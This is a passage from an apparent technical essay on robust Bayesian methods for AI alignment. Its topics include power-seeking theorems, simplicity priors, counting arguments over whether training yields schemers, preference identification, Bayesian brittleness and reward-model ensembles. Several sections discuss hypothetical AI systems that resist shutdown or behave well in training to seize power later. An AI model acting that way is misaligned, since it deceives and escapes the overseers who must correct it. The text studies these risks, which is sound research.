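Marklund and colleagues call this Goldilocks' law, and compare the restriction to the common practices of keeping a language model close to its pretrained version and stopping training early. The law guarantees that a useful setting exists, but it doesn't give a method for finding that setting or an estimate of how much value it adds. Marklund and colleagues also suggest letting the agent ask questions and update its proxy while it works. Their lower bounds don't rule this out, because the bounds apply to a proxy that the designer fixes before the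 agent learns about its environment.

### Permuting the rewards

In 2021 Alex Turner and colleagues proved results that hold without independence. Suppose an assistant can shut down now, or continue and later complete either project A or project B. There are six ways to assign any three different scores to these three outcomes. In four of them a project gets the highest score, so continuing is best. With 99 projects, continuing is best in 99 per cent of the assignments.

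Turner calls the set of all such reassignments the *orbit* of a reward function. Suppose the options that remain after one action include a copy of those that remain after another. Then for every reward function, the action that leaves more options is at least as good as the other under at least half of the orbit. In many environments, avoiding shutdown is therefore better under most of the orbit.

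The same reasoning applies to priors. Suppose a designer thinks that shutdown is best with probability 80 per cent, project A with 15 per cent and project B with 5 per cent. Reassigning these probabilities among the three options gives six priors, and under four of them continuing with A or B is more likely to be best than shutdown. But the designer's own prior gives continuing only a 20 per cent chance of being best. The result concerns most priors in the orbit, and the designer may have good reasons for holding one of the exceptions. Developers who train an assistant to accept shutdown are deliberately trying to produce an exception.

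A robust Bayesian who considered all six priors plausible would report that the probability that continuing is best lies between 20 and 95 per cent. Averaging the six gives 67 per cent, but this assumes that each is equally likely to be right.

How worrying the result is depends on whose reward function is unknown. If it is the user's, an assistant that keeps options open is being sensibly careful, as it would be in not breaking a vase the user might value. If the unknown function is instead a goal that training has left in the system, the result is dangerous, because the system might resist shutdown to pursue that goal. A prior for that case has to describe what training produces, and the permutation theorems contain no information about training.

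Turner later judged the theorems correct but practically irrelevant to alignment, because training uses rewards to adjust a network without necessarily making them the network's goals, and because real policies aren't optimal. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* drops the assumption of optimality, but its argument still relies on counting permutations.

### Simplicity

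People's values surely have some structure, which suggests giving simple reward functions more weight. The standard way to do this is the *universal distribution*,

$$\mathbf m(x)=2^{-K(x)},$$

where $K(x)$, the *Kolmogorov complexity* of $x$, is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs $x$. Each extra bit halves the probability. According to *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016), one gets an equivalent distribution by feeding coin flips to a universal computer as its program.

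The best argument for this prior is that it covers every alternative that a computer could calculate. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* gives the theorem. For any computable distribution $f$ there is a constant $c_f$, roughly the length of the shortest program for $f$, such that

$$\mathbf m(x) > 2^{-c_f}f(x)\quad\text{for every }x.$$

If the true distribution takes 1,000 bits to describe, the universal distribution gives the data a probability at most about $2^{1000}$ times lower than the true distribution does. However much data arrives, the total loss in log probability is at most about 1,000 bits. *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* concludes that using the universal distribution is provably as good as using the true prior, if the true prior is computable.

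The inequality also means that the universal distribution gives a small weight to every computable prior, including very unfavorable ones. Ming Li and Paul Vitányi used this inequality to prove that the average case is as hard as the worst case under the universal distribution, a theorem presented in the survey *Average-Case Complexity*.

To see why, take an algorithm that always halts, and let $T(x)$ be its running time on input $x$. A short program can find the slowest input of length $n$ by running the algorithm on every input of that length. Once we know $n$, the slowest input therefore takes only about $c$ bits to describe, where $c$ covers the algorithm and the search but doesn't grow with $n$. Among inputs of length $n$, it has a probability of at least about $2^{-c}$. If $\mathbf m_n$ is the universal distribution restricted to these inputs, then

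$$2^{-c}\max_{|x|=n}T(x)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathbf m_n}[T(x)]\;\le\;\max_{|x|=n}T(x).$$

Suppose the worst case takes $2^n$ steps and $c$ is 100. The average for 200-bit inputs is then at least $2^{100}$ steps (about $10^{30}$), even if every other input is easy.

Let $x$ encode a reward function and $T(x)$ be the number of questions a learning algorithm asks before it learns that function. If this number grows exponentially in the worst case, it also grows exponentially on average under this prior. A designer therefore can't avoid an exponential lower bound by assuming that people's reward functions are simple in Kolmogorov's sense.

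The theorem is much weaker when the loss is bounded. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, regret is at most 2, and with $c$ at 100 the same argument guarantees only that the average regret is at least $2^{-99}$. For a language model, $c$ could be billions of bits, because the search program has to contain the model. We can therefore learn from the theorem how losses grow, but almost nothing about how likely a particular system is to fail.

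The hard inputs in the proof are also peculiar. They have short descriptions that take extremely long to unpack. *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity* (2022) describes a result by Antunes and Fortnow about problems that are easy on average under every distribution that a fast program can sample from. Under a strong assumption about replacing randomness in algorithms, these are exactly the problems that some algorithm can solve in time

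$$2^{O(K^{\text{poly}}(x)-K(x)+\log|x|)}$$

on every input, where $K^{\text{poly}}(x)$ is the length of the shortest program that produces $x$ quickly. Only inputs with a large gap between the two complexities can take very long. A prior that penalizes slow programs as well as long ones would give such inputs little weight. That seems reasonable for people's reward functions, since nobody made them by searching for one algorithm's worst failure. But evolution and culture are long computations too, so human values might also have short descriptions that take a long time to unpack.

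### Is a misaligned goal simple?

Researchers also use simplicity to predict which goals training produces, but they disagree about which goals it favors. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that a simplicity prior favors honest theories of the world over theories with a hidden agenda, because the agenda makes a theory longer, and ten extra bits reduce a theory's prior probability by a factor of 1,024. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) warns that training may favor simple misaligned solutions, even when only perfectly aligned behavior fits the data best, because specifying what people want might take thousands of pages.

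Both could be right, since they make different comparisons. Adding a secret goal to an honest theory makes the theory longer, but replacing a complicated set of human values with a crude substitute makes it shorter. If the crude substitute is 100 bits shorter, its prior probability is higher by a factor of $2^{100}$, and the right goal becomes more probable only if the training data favor it by a larger factor.

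Turner used permutations to derive a lower bound on the probability of bad goals. Adding code that swaps the scores of some outcomes can turn a program for a reward function that makes shutdown optimal into one that makes continuing optimal. If the extra code takes 15 bits, the functions that favor continuing have at least 1/32,768 of the total probability of those that favor shutdown. Turner thought the true ratio was much higher. Even the lower bound rules out the hope that every reward function favoring continued operation is vastly more complicated than those favoring shutdown.

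### Counting goals

A *schemer* is a model that behaves well during training in order to gain power later. In a report on schemers, Joe Carlsmith described an argument that training will probably produce one. A great many goals would give a model a reason to scheme, while a model that isn't a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to earn a high reward, so there are more possible schemers. Carlsmith prefers a looser version, which concludes only that schemers deserve substantial probability.

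Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object that the same reasoning would show that neural networks can't learn arithmetic. In one experiment, researchers trained a network on 992 addition problems with four-digit numbers. There are 100 million such problems and 19,999 possible answers, so about $10^{430{,}000{,}000}$ functions fit the training problems perfectly. Nearly all of these functions give wrong answers to nearly all the other problems, but the network still generalized.

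Networks can represent functions that fit their training data but fail on new data, though ordinary training avoids them. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to fail this way and found them close to networks that generalize well. Belrose and Pope infer that training doesn't sample uniformly from the functions that fit the data. They reject the *principle of indifference*, which gives every possibility equal probability when we have no reason to favor any, and put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less.

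Evan Hubinger and others replied that one should count settings of the network's parameters instead of functions. Suppose a network has $N$ bits of parameters, and a behavior fixes $k$ of them. The other bits can take any value, so $2^{N-k}$ settings produce that behavior, a fraction $2^{-k}$ of the total. Counting settings therefore amounts to a simplicity prior. It predicts that the network will learn addition, because the rule for addition fixes far fewer bits than a table of arbitrary answers.

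This answers the parody but doesn't show that schemers are likely. Suppose a helpful goal fixes 50 bits and each misaligned goal fixes 60. Each misaligned goal is then 1,024 times less likely than the helpful one, so a million of them together are about 1,000 times as likely as the helpful goal, but a hundred are only a tenth as likely. Nobody knows these numbers for a real model. Computing time could also matter, since a schemer must track both the truth and its cover story.

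A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay cited a game-playing system as evidence against counting arguments. Researchers trained it to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a level, and it learned to go right instead. Moving the coin in a couple of per cent of the training episodes fixed this, although countless strange goals still fitted the data. Another commenter replied that a capable schemer would give the right answers in training whatever its goal. If so, more examples of good behavior can't distinguish a schemer from an honest model, just as more passes on a safety test can't rule out harmful systems that always pass it.

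### Which things to count

*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) compares the dispute to a puzzle by the mathematician Joseph Bertrand. An equilateral triangle sits inside a circle, with its corners on the circle. How likely is a random chord of the circle to be longer than the triangle's sides?

| How to draw the chord | Probability |
|---|---|
| Join two random points on the circle | 1/3 |
| Pick a random point along a radius and draw the chord at right angles to it | 1/2 |
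| Pick a random point inside the circle as the chord's midpoint | 1/4 |

Each method treats a different quantity as uniform, and nothing in the question favors one quantity over another. If these three methods were the only candidates, a robust Bayesian would report a range from 1/4 to 1/2 and then try to find out how the chord was drawn. Similarly, a person can spread probability evenly over an AI's goals, its behaviors or its parameters, and get a different risk of misalignment each time.

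The post gives the example of DNA sequences that could produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse. Perhaps only a tiny fraction of these would produce legs, yet evolution easily produces intelligent animals with legs because it selects for legs. A reader objected that friendly goals would be rare under almost any way of counting. The author replied that this objection is itself a counting argument, applied to ways of counting.

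The same reader doubted that anyone can do without a single probability. Suppose someone offers a bet that pays a billion dollars if superintelligence doesn't kill everyone and costs one cent if it does. Accepting shows only that a person puts the probability of survival above about one in 100 billion, which is a lower bound rather than a single probability. A person whose priors range from 10 to 90 per cent can take this bet, because it is favorable under every prior, and still refuse both sides of an even bet. The author describes being similarly reluctant to bet near even odds and more willing further away.

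### Measuring what training favors

The probability we need is the chance that a training run ends with a particular kind of model. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) separates this from the share of parameter settings that produce the same behavior. If training starts from random parameters $\theta_i$ and ends at $\theta_f$, the probability that it finds a function $f$ that fits the data $S$ is

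$$P_{\text{OPT}}(f\mid S)=\int \mathbf 1[\theta_f\text{ computes }f]\;P_{\text{OPT}}(\theta_f\mid\theta_i,S)\,P(\theta_i)\,d\theta_i\,d\theta_f.$$

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimate how large a region of parameter space shares a trained network's behavior. They start at the network's parameters and move in random directions until its predictions change by a set amount. From these distances they calculate how likely random initial parameters are to fall in the region. For a language model with 31 million parameters, the estimate is one in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$.

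Scherlis and Belrose also trained an image classifier to do badly on new images while still fitting its training data. By the end of training, it occupied a smaller region than a normal classifier, as expected if networks generalize well because simple functions occupy larger regions. For much of training, however, its region was larger. They think training probably does not pick networks exactly in proportion to prior probability and fit, but find it more reasonable that it chooses between separate regions of good networks this way.

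These estimates are still too rough to compare aligned and misaligned goals. The simplest version of the method typically gives estimates that are millions of orders of magnitude too low. Scherlis and Belrose improved it by sampling more often in directions where the network changes slowly, but they don't know how close the new estimates are. The errors for aligned and misaligned networks would have to agree to within a few orders of magnitude to tell odds of 1,000 to 1 from odds of 1 to 1,000.

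In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) use the rarity of dangerous predictors to argue for safety. They propose a system that only estimates how probable statements are, with a guardrail that withholds an answer if the system predicts that giving it would cause too much harm. A dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions to get past the guardrail. They argue that such patterns are rare among randomly initialized networks, and that training does not directly favor them because it never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world. Given these premises, they prove that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor.

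The probability of coordinated errors depends on whether they have a common cause. If a disaster requires 100 independent underestimates, each with a probability of 10 per cent, its probability is $10^{-100}$. If one misconception causes all 100, the probability could be 10 per cent. The independence assumption that makes safe proxies look nearly impossible in Marklund's model would make dangerous predictors look nearly impossible here. Bengio and colleagues have a better reason to expect these errors to be rare, because they also restrict how the predictor is trained. But their argument excludes reinforcement learning that rewards a system for bringing about future events, so it doesn't cover a coding agent trained to get results.

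*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rates the likelihood that training leads to deceptive alignment as "very unlikely to plausible", depending on the model's inductive biases and how people deploy it. A range this wide can leave a decision unsettled. If deploying a system is worth 1 point when it is aligned and −100 when it is a schemer, deployment has a positive expected value only if the chance of a schemer is below about 1 per cent. At Belrose and Pope's figure of 0.1 per cent, the expected value is 0.9 points, but for a designer whose class of priors extends to 10 per cent, the worst-case expected value is −9.1.

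For small models, researchers could narrow the range by repeating the training many times. If 300 independent runs produced no schemers, they could be 95 per cent confident that the rate was below 1 per cent. They would need a test that schemers can't pass, though, and nobody can afford to train a frontier model 300 times.

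## When the range of answers stays wide

With enough data, people who start from different priors usually come to agree, so a robust Bayesian can hope that the range of answers over a class of priors will narrow. But data can only settle a question if its answer affects what we observe. In the earlier safety test, more passes could not rule out a harmful system that always passes. Feedback about what people want can have the same weakness.

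### What feedback can identify

A feature of the reward function is *identified* if unlimited data of the available kind would settle it. Suppose a coding assistant offers to tidy users' code, and 60 per cent accept. Some want tidier code, while others accept because they assume the assistant knows best. If a share $w$ of users want tidying and always accept, and a fraction $d$ of the others accept out of deference, the acceptance rate is

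$$a = w + (1-w)\,d.$$

Unlimited data would reveal $a$, but not $w$ and $d$ separately. If $d$ can be anything from 0 to 0.5, an acceptance rate of 60 per cent is compatible with any $w$ from 20 to 60 per cent. Econometricians call this interval the *identified set* and say that $w$ is *partially identified*.

A single prior can hide the problem. All combinations of $w$ and $d$ that give the same acceptance rate predict the data equally well, so Bayes' theorem never changes their relative probabilities. A designer who is sure that $d$ is 0.1 will end up certain that 56 per cent of users want tidying, while one who is sure that $d$ is 0.4 will end up certain that 33 per cent do. Christensen, Moon and Schorfheide (2023), in *Optimal Decision Rules when Payoffs are Partially Identified*, point out that decisions can therefore depend on the prior even with unlimited data.

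### Separating what people want from how they choose

The limit of 0.5 on deference is an assumption about how people's wants lead to choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, examine what an AI could learn without such an assumption. They describe a person by a reward function and a *planner*, which turns the reward function into behavior and includes all the person's biases. They suppose that the AI knows what the person would do in every situation, so it has nothing more to learn by watching.

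Even then, the AI can't tell what the person wants. For example, if a user always accepts patches and always rejects rewrites, at least three explanations fit.

| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about the user |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for accepting a patch or rejecting a rewrite, 0 otherwise | Wants patches and chooses well |
| Choose the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for accepting a patch or rejecting a rewrite, 0 otherwise | Wants rewrites and always chooses wrongly |
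| Accept patches and reject rewrites, whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Has no preference |

The last planner ignores the reward function, so it produces the same behavior when paired with any reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that behavior alone cannot rule out any reward function.

A policy's regret under a reward function and its regret under the reversed function add up to the gap between the best and worst attainable rewards, so at least one of the two is half the gap or more. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues that gives the same bound: for any policy, some reward function produces at least half the largest possible regret.

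Preferring simple explanations, for example by using the universal distribution, doesn't rule out the odd pairs in the table. A planner and a reward function together determine the person's behavior, so describing the pair takes at least about as many bits as describing the behavior. Each pair in the table needs only a description of the behavior and a short program, so it is about as simple as any explanation can be. Reversing both the planner and the reward function of a sensible explanation also takes only a short program. The resulting explanation, in which the person wants the opposite of everything and always chooses wrongly, is therefore about as simple as the sensible one.

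Explanations that are "about as simple" can still have very different prior odds. A difference of 20 bits would give odds of about a million to one, and Armstrong and Mindermann don't show which explanation it would favor. The result also depends on the programming language. One could design a language in which the sensible explanation has the shortest description, but its designer would already need to know that explanation.

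Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible explanation is considerably more complex than the odd ones, because it has to include people's biases in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person's planner would have to include many such facts. The argument is plausible, but they don't offer it as a proof.

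Their solution is to add *normative assumptions*, assumptions about what people want or how rational they are that can't be learned from observation. People must already share some of these, because they often agree about what someone else wants. Before this result, Owain Evans and colleagues had inferred preferences together with particular biases, such as short-sighted planning. Armstrong and Mindermann also mention a promising 2019 method that initially assumes people are nearly rational, then adjusts the planner to fit their systematic mistakes. Asking people what they want doesn't avoid the problem, because an answer is also behavior. But the assumption that people usually answer honestly is easier to defend than most assumptions about how they choose.

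### One prior for what the data identify

Econometricians face a similar problem when data show how an economy moves but not fully why. Lim describes a solution that Raffaella Giacomini and Toru Kitagawa proposed in 2021, which combines a single prior for the quantities the data identify with every possible prior for the rest.

In the tidying example, the designer would choose one prior for the acceptance rate and allow every division of that rate into preference and deference. The designer can then report the range of posterior means for $w$ and a *robust credible region*, an interval that contains $w$ with a probability of at least 95 per cent under every prior in the class. The results below use a uniform prior on the acceptance rate.

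| Users asked, of whom 60% accept | Range of posterior means for $w$ | 95% robust credible region |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 to 60% | 0 to 69% |
| 10,000 | 20 to 60% | 18 to 61% |
| Unlimited | 20 to 60% | 20 to 60% |

More data shrinks the credible region until only the identified set is left. According to *SVARs with breaks* (2024), the region also contains the true identified set at the stated rate in large samples.

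The range is sometimes narrow. *Fast Posterior Sampling in Tightly Identified SVARs Using 'Soft' Sign Restrictions* (2026) applies the method to a model of the oil market. For the effects of an oil supply shock, the robust intervals are close to the ordinary Bayesian ones, so the untestable part of the prior has little effect on the result. In some other applications, researchers using robust methods have found that much of the apparent information came from that part of the prior.

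Christensen and colleagues use the same division to make decisions. For each possible value of the identified quantities, they calculate each action's worst regret over the identified set. They then average these regrets over the uncertainty the data leave about those quantities, and choose the action with the lowest average. Kitagawa and Martinalli's *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) proposes a similar rule for setting interest rates.

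Christensen and colleagues' main example is the decision whether to offer job training to young people in Germany, based on 14 randomized trials in other populations. They assume that the effects in two populations differ by at most a constant times the difference between the populations' characteristics. When they used the constant from an earlier study, no possible effect was compatible with all the estimates, so they made the constant ten times as large. Data can therefore show that a class is too narrow even when they can't show which member is right.

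### Bayesian brittleness

*On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* (Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan, 2013) gives a much more serious result. Suppose a company wants to know the average satisfaction score its users would give, on a scale from 0 to 1. The unknown is now the whole distribution of scores, so a prior is a probability distribution over distributions. The designer can't specify all of the prior, but specifies the joint probabilities of the score distribution's first $k$ *moments*: the average score, the average squared score, and so on. The class contains every prior that agrees with these probabilities.

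The longer paper, *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World* (2013), proves that such a class can leave the answer almost unconstrained. As the company records the scores more precisely, the lowest and highest posterior estimates of the average approach 0 and 1. This happens however many moments the designer specifies and however many scores the company collects. The only condition is that the designer's prior on the moments has a density, and so doesn't concentrate on isolated values.

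Small errors in a model can have the same effect. In an example by Owhadi and colleagues, a company observes a single score of 0.5, and the estimated average under the original model is also 0.5. A second model is almost the same except in a narrow gap around 0.5, where scores are a billion times less likely. Only the distributions with averages very close to 1 lack this gap. They gave the observed score a low probability to begin with, but they now give it a much higher probability than the others do, so the estimated average jumps to nearly 1.

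The trick works whenever a single observation is less probable than the error the designer allows in the model, because the error can then remove that observation from nearly every hypothesis. A coin flip is safe because each outcome has a probability of about one half. Owhadi and colleagues confirm that Bayesian methods are robust when there are finitely many outcomes, or when a finite number of parameters describes everything the designer doesn't know. But they expect brittleness to affect fine-grained approximations of continuous data too. Conversations with an AI system may belong in this group, because any particular long transcript has a tiny probability.

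The result for moments can require extraordinary precision. For one observation recorded to within $\delta$, and a uniform prior on the possible moments, the highest posterior estimate is at least

$$1-4e\left(\frac{2k\delta}{e}\right)^{1/(2k+1)}.$$

With one moment, this guarantees an estimate of 0.9 when $\delta$ is about one in a million. With ten moments, the same guarantee requires a $\delta$ of about $2\times 10^{-44}$. Brittleness could occur at a coarser precision than the formula requires, but Owhadi and colleagues agree that specifying enough moments may prevent it at a fixed precision.

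Some statisticians would dismiss the worst priors because they depend on the data. Owhadi and colleagues reply that worst priors always depend on the data, so this objection would rule out all robust Bayesian analysis.

A robust Bayesian can still reject a prior that no sensible person would have held before seeing the data. For example, a designer could suspect before a safety test that some harmful systems always pass, but hardly anyone would expect a gap at exactly the score that later turns up.

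Owhadi and colleagues also tried excluding priors that make the data too improbable. Suppose the designer's prior allows a probability of at most one half that a score is 0.75 or higher. If every distribution must give the data a probability within a factor $\alpha$ of some reference value, two hypotheses can differ by a factor of at most $\alpha^2$ in how well they explain the data. The highest posterior probability is then

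$$\frac{1}{1+1/\alpha^2},$$

which is 0.8 when $\alpha$ is 2 and 0.99 when it is 10. When $\alpha$ is 1, it stays at one half, but only because the data are equally probable under every hypothesis and teach the designer nothing. Owhadi and colleagues conclude that learning and robustness pull against each other.

### Replies to brittleness

*On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems* (Sprungk, 2019) shows that the result depends on how a small change is measured. If two priors differ by a total variation distance $t$, their posteriors differ by at most $2t/Z$, where $Z$ is the average likelihood of the data under the first prior, with likelihoods scaled so that none exceeds 1. When $Z$ is 0.1, priors that differ by 0.01 give posteriors that differ by at most 0.2.

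For changes to the model, Sprungk compares the log-likelihoods of the observed data. By this measure, the two models of satisfaction scores are far apart, because the gap changes the log-likelihood by about 21 for nearly every hypothesis. But his bound weakens as data accumulate, because $Z$ usually shrinks, and once it falls below $2t$ the bound allows any difference. Sprungk confirms that posteriors can become more sensitive with more data, since a tiny change to the prior can remove the small region around the truth.

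Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, offer a practical remedy for models that are slightly wrong. Instead of assuming that the model produced exactly the observed data, they assume only that it produced something close. In a common version, this amounts to treating $n$ observations as if there were only

$$\frac{1}{1/n+1/\alpha},$$

where a smaller $\alpha$ allows for larger errors (this $\alpha$ is unrelated to the factor above).

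Suppose a company asks whether users are evenly split between two styles of code, and recording errors may shift the result by about 2 percentage points. Miller and Dunson's formula then gives an $\alpha$ of 1,250. If 51 per cent of a million answers favor one style, an ordinary Bayesian analysis that starts with even odds all but rules out an even split, while the coarsened analysis gives an even split a probability of about 96 per cent. If 56 per cent favor one style, that probability falls to about 0.3 per cent, so the coarsened analysis still detects larger differences.

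The drawback is that a million answers count as only about 1,248, and no amount of data can count as more than 1,250, so the prior always keeps some influence. Miller and Dunson address errors in the model, so a designer would still need to examine a class of priors separately.

### Evidence that widens the range

New evidence can also make a range wider. *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing* (2021) gives an example with two coins. The first is fair, and the second lands heads with an unknown probability $p$ between 0 and 1. Before anyone tosses them, the probability that they match is

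$$\tfrac12 p+\tfrac12(1-p)=\tfrac12,$$

whatever $p$ is. If the first coin lands heads, the coins match only if the second does too, so the probability becomes $p$, which could be anything from 0 to 1. If the first coin lands tails, it becomes $1-p$, which could also be anything. Either result turns an exact answer into no answer.

Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman studied this effect, called *dilation*, in the 1990s. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) says dilation occurs when the range of probabilities for an event widens whichever result one observes. Owhadi and colleagues describe brittleness as an extreme form of dilation.

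Dilation can arise when people oversee an AI system. Suppose half of a coding assistant's changes are good, and a reviewer judges both good and bad changes correctly with a probability between 30 and 90 per cent. Before the review, a change has exactly a 50 per cent chance of being good. That figure is exact only because it doesn't depend on the reviewer. After an approval the chance is between 30 and 90 per cent, and after a rejection it is between 10 and 70 per cent.

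A designer who uses the conditional Γ-minimax rule might therefore prefer not to see the review. This is a form of the inconsistency between plans and later choices described earlier. Other ways of updating can avoid dilation, and *Constriction for sets of probabilities* (2023) studies some that narrow the range instead. But *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* warns that when a range narrows no matter what one observes, it is "as if some knowledge is created out of thin air". In the review example, the designer would do better to find out how reliable the reviewer is. If the reviewer correctly judged 80 of 100 changes whose quality was already known, the plausible range for $p$ would shrink to roughly 71 to 87 per cent.

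### When no response is safe for everyone

If the range stays wide, a cautious designer might choose only responses that are good under every remaining reward function. Hanneke and colleagues call this *pessimism* and show that it sometimes works. Suppose the possible responses to a request run from the smallest change to the largest, and each user accepts everything up to some unknown limit. If at least one candidate is acceptable, the smallest one must be. A method that first learns a good-or-bad label for each response and then picks one labeled good can fail here, because it cannot determine the limit for a new request.

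Pessimism fails in another of their examples, adapted here to the coding assistant. For one task, a rewrite is acceptable and a patch may not be. For every other task the reverse is true, and nobody knows which task is the exception. When a new task arrives, a patch could be bad because the task might be the exception, and a rewrite could be bad because it might not be. Neither response is good under every remaining reward function, so a pessimistic rule gives no way to choose between them.

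Yet the assistant can easily solve the problem by patching every time unless it has already seen a patch fail on the same task. If the exceptional task is common, the assistant will probably learn of it from the training data, and if it is rare, getting it wrong does little harm on average. This guarantee still covers every reward function in the class, but it averages over tasks, whereas pessimism requires a safe response to each one.

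Hanneke and colleagues' general method learns to compare responses in pairs, then runs a tournament among the candidates and picks the one with the most wins. Suppose 5 of 47 candidates are good and the method ranks the good response higher in every good-bad pair. Each good response then beats all 42 bad ones, while a bad response can beat at most the other 41 bad ones, so the winner is good. The method does not require a response that all the remaining reward functions accept.

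### Narrowing the range

A designer can narrow a range by restricting the shape of the priors or models. In the earlier example with six intervals, requiring a single peak cut one range by two thirds. Limiting how steeply a density can change would exclude the narrow gap in the brittleness example. Such limits are reasonable if the designer would have accepted them before seeing the data. In the tidying example, lowering the limit on deference from 0.5 to 0.2 would narrow the range for the share who want tidying from 20–60 per cent to 50–60 per cent. But the designer can't tell from acceptance rates alone whether the lower limit is right.

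A different kind of feedback could narrow the range. The company could offer some users a rewrite that it knows is pointless and count how many accept. If 30 per cent do, and people defer equally often to real offers, then 43 per cent of users want tidying. If deference to real offers could be 10 percentage points higher or lower, the range is 33 to 50 per cent. Assuming that people defer to pointless and real offers at similar rates is still a normative assumption of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann say we need, but a fairly modest one.

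When neither remedy is available, the width of the range is worth reporting, because a single prior would have hidden it. Owhadi and colleagues, like the engineers with the gas pipes, would leave a system's safety undecided if its possible failure probabilities lie on both sides of the required threshold, although a regulator could still refuse approval for lack of information. A range is much less useful if it would run from 0 to 1 whatever the data, since the designer could have reported it without collecting any.

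A good decision is sometimes possible even when the range stays wide. If between 20 and 60 per cent of users want tidying, always patching has an average regret of up to 6 points and always rewriting up to 8, while patching and asking has the lowest worst-case regret, at 3 points whatever the share. Narrowing the range to 33–50 per cent wouldn't change that choice, so the company would have little reason to run the extra experiment unless it thought the share might be below 30 per cent, where patching without asking is better.

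## What happened when these rules were tried on reward models

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a reward model to predict which of two responses people would prefer, then train a language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Over-optimization happens when the scores keep rising while the responses get worse.

One remedy is to train several reward models and look at where they disagree. Such an *ensemble* can serve as a rough prior, since each model is one guess at the true reward function. The developer can score a response by the models' average score, their lowest score, or something in between.

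### From the mean to the minimum

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a formula that covers the whole range. Suppose model $i$ gives a response the score $r_i$ and has weight $p_i$ in the ensemble. An adversary may change the weights to $q_i$, but has to pay $\beta$ times the KL divergence between the new weights and the old ones. The response's robust score is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

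$$\min_q \sum_i q_i\Big(r_i+\beta\log\frac{q_i}{p_i}\Big).$$

At the minimum, moving a little weight from one model to another must leave the total unchanged. This requires the bracket to have the same value $c$ for every model, so $q_i=p_i\,e^{(c-r_i)/\beta}$, and the total is also $c$. Since the new weights must add up to 1,

$$c=-\beta\log\sum_i p_i\,e^{-r_i/\beta}=-\beta\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

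Suppose eight models give a response a score of 1 and two give it −1.

| β | Adversary's weight on the two low scores | Robust score | Mean minus variance/2β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 20% | 0.6 (the mean) | 0.6 |
| 1 | 65% | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| 0.25 | 99.9% | −0.60 | −0.68 |
| 0.1 | Almost 100% | −0.84 | −2.6 |
| Close to 0 | 100% | −1 (the minimum) | Falls without limit |

The last column shows a common rule that penalizes disagreement between the models. It equals the robust score exactly when the scores follow a normal distribution. Otherwise it can fall below the lowest score in the ensemble, which no weighting of the models could produce. With only five models, the estimated variance is typically off by about 71 per cent.

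This formula penalizes the adversary for moving away from the base prior, whereas a Γ-minimax rule restricts it to a class of priors. The formula also lets the adversary choose new weights for each response, which makes the adversary stronger. For example, an ensemble could consist of the fix-only and tidy-up functions from the first coding example. Patching and rewriting each have a minimum score of 0 across the two functions, so a policy that does each half the time also scores 0, even though it averages 5 points under either function.

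Hahami and colleagues report no experiments, so their formula organizes the possible rules but doesn't show which value of $\beta$ works best. Evidence on that comes from earlier studies.

### The first ensemble experiments

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) compared the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They followed a design by Leo Gao and colleagues, using a "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human raters. They used the gold model to label which response was better in pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts, then trained five much smaller proxy models, usually with 44 million parameters each, on those labels. In one version of the experiment, they reversed a quarter of the labels to simulate disagreement between human raters.

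Coste and colleagues first used the proxies to pick the best of up to 12,500 responses. Compared with a single proxy, ensembles raised the final gold reward by up to about 30 per cent with clean labels and 75 per cent with noisy ones. With noisy labels, using the ensemble's mean score still led to over-optimization, but using its minimum score or penalizing variance did not. When they instead trained the language model by reinforcement learning, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced over-optimization, but prevented it only when combined with a small KL penalty. A single proxy needed a KL penalty 20 times as large, which made the final model noticeably worse.

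*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) found less reason for caution. The team trained five language models from scratch with different random seeds, then used human preference data to make five reward models from each. All 25 were about equally accurate on familiar data. But two reward models built on different language models disagreed about the best of 16 responses more than half the time.

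They used the largest of these reward models to choose among candidate summaries of Reddit posts. They then used an even larger reward model to compare the chosen summaries with the original language model's.

| Reward used to choose the summary | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| Single reward model | 85.3% |
| Mean of five built on the same language model | 87.3% |
| Mean of five built on different language models | 90% |

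The mean usually performed best or close to it, and the minimum generally did worse than the alternatives. The cautious rules did slightly better only for summarization with the smaller reward models. Together with Coste and colleagues' results for noisy labels, this suggests that cautious rules help most when each model makes large errors of its own.

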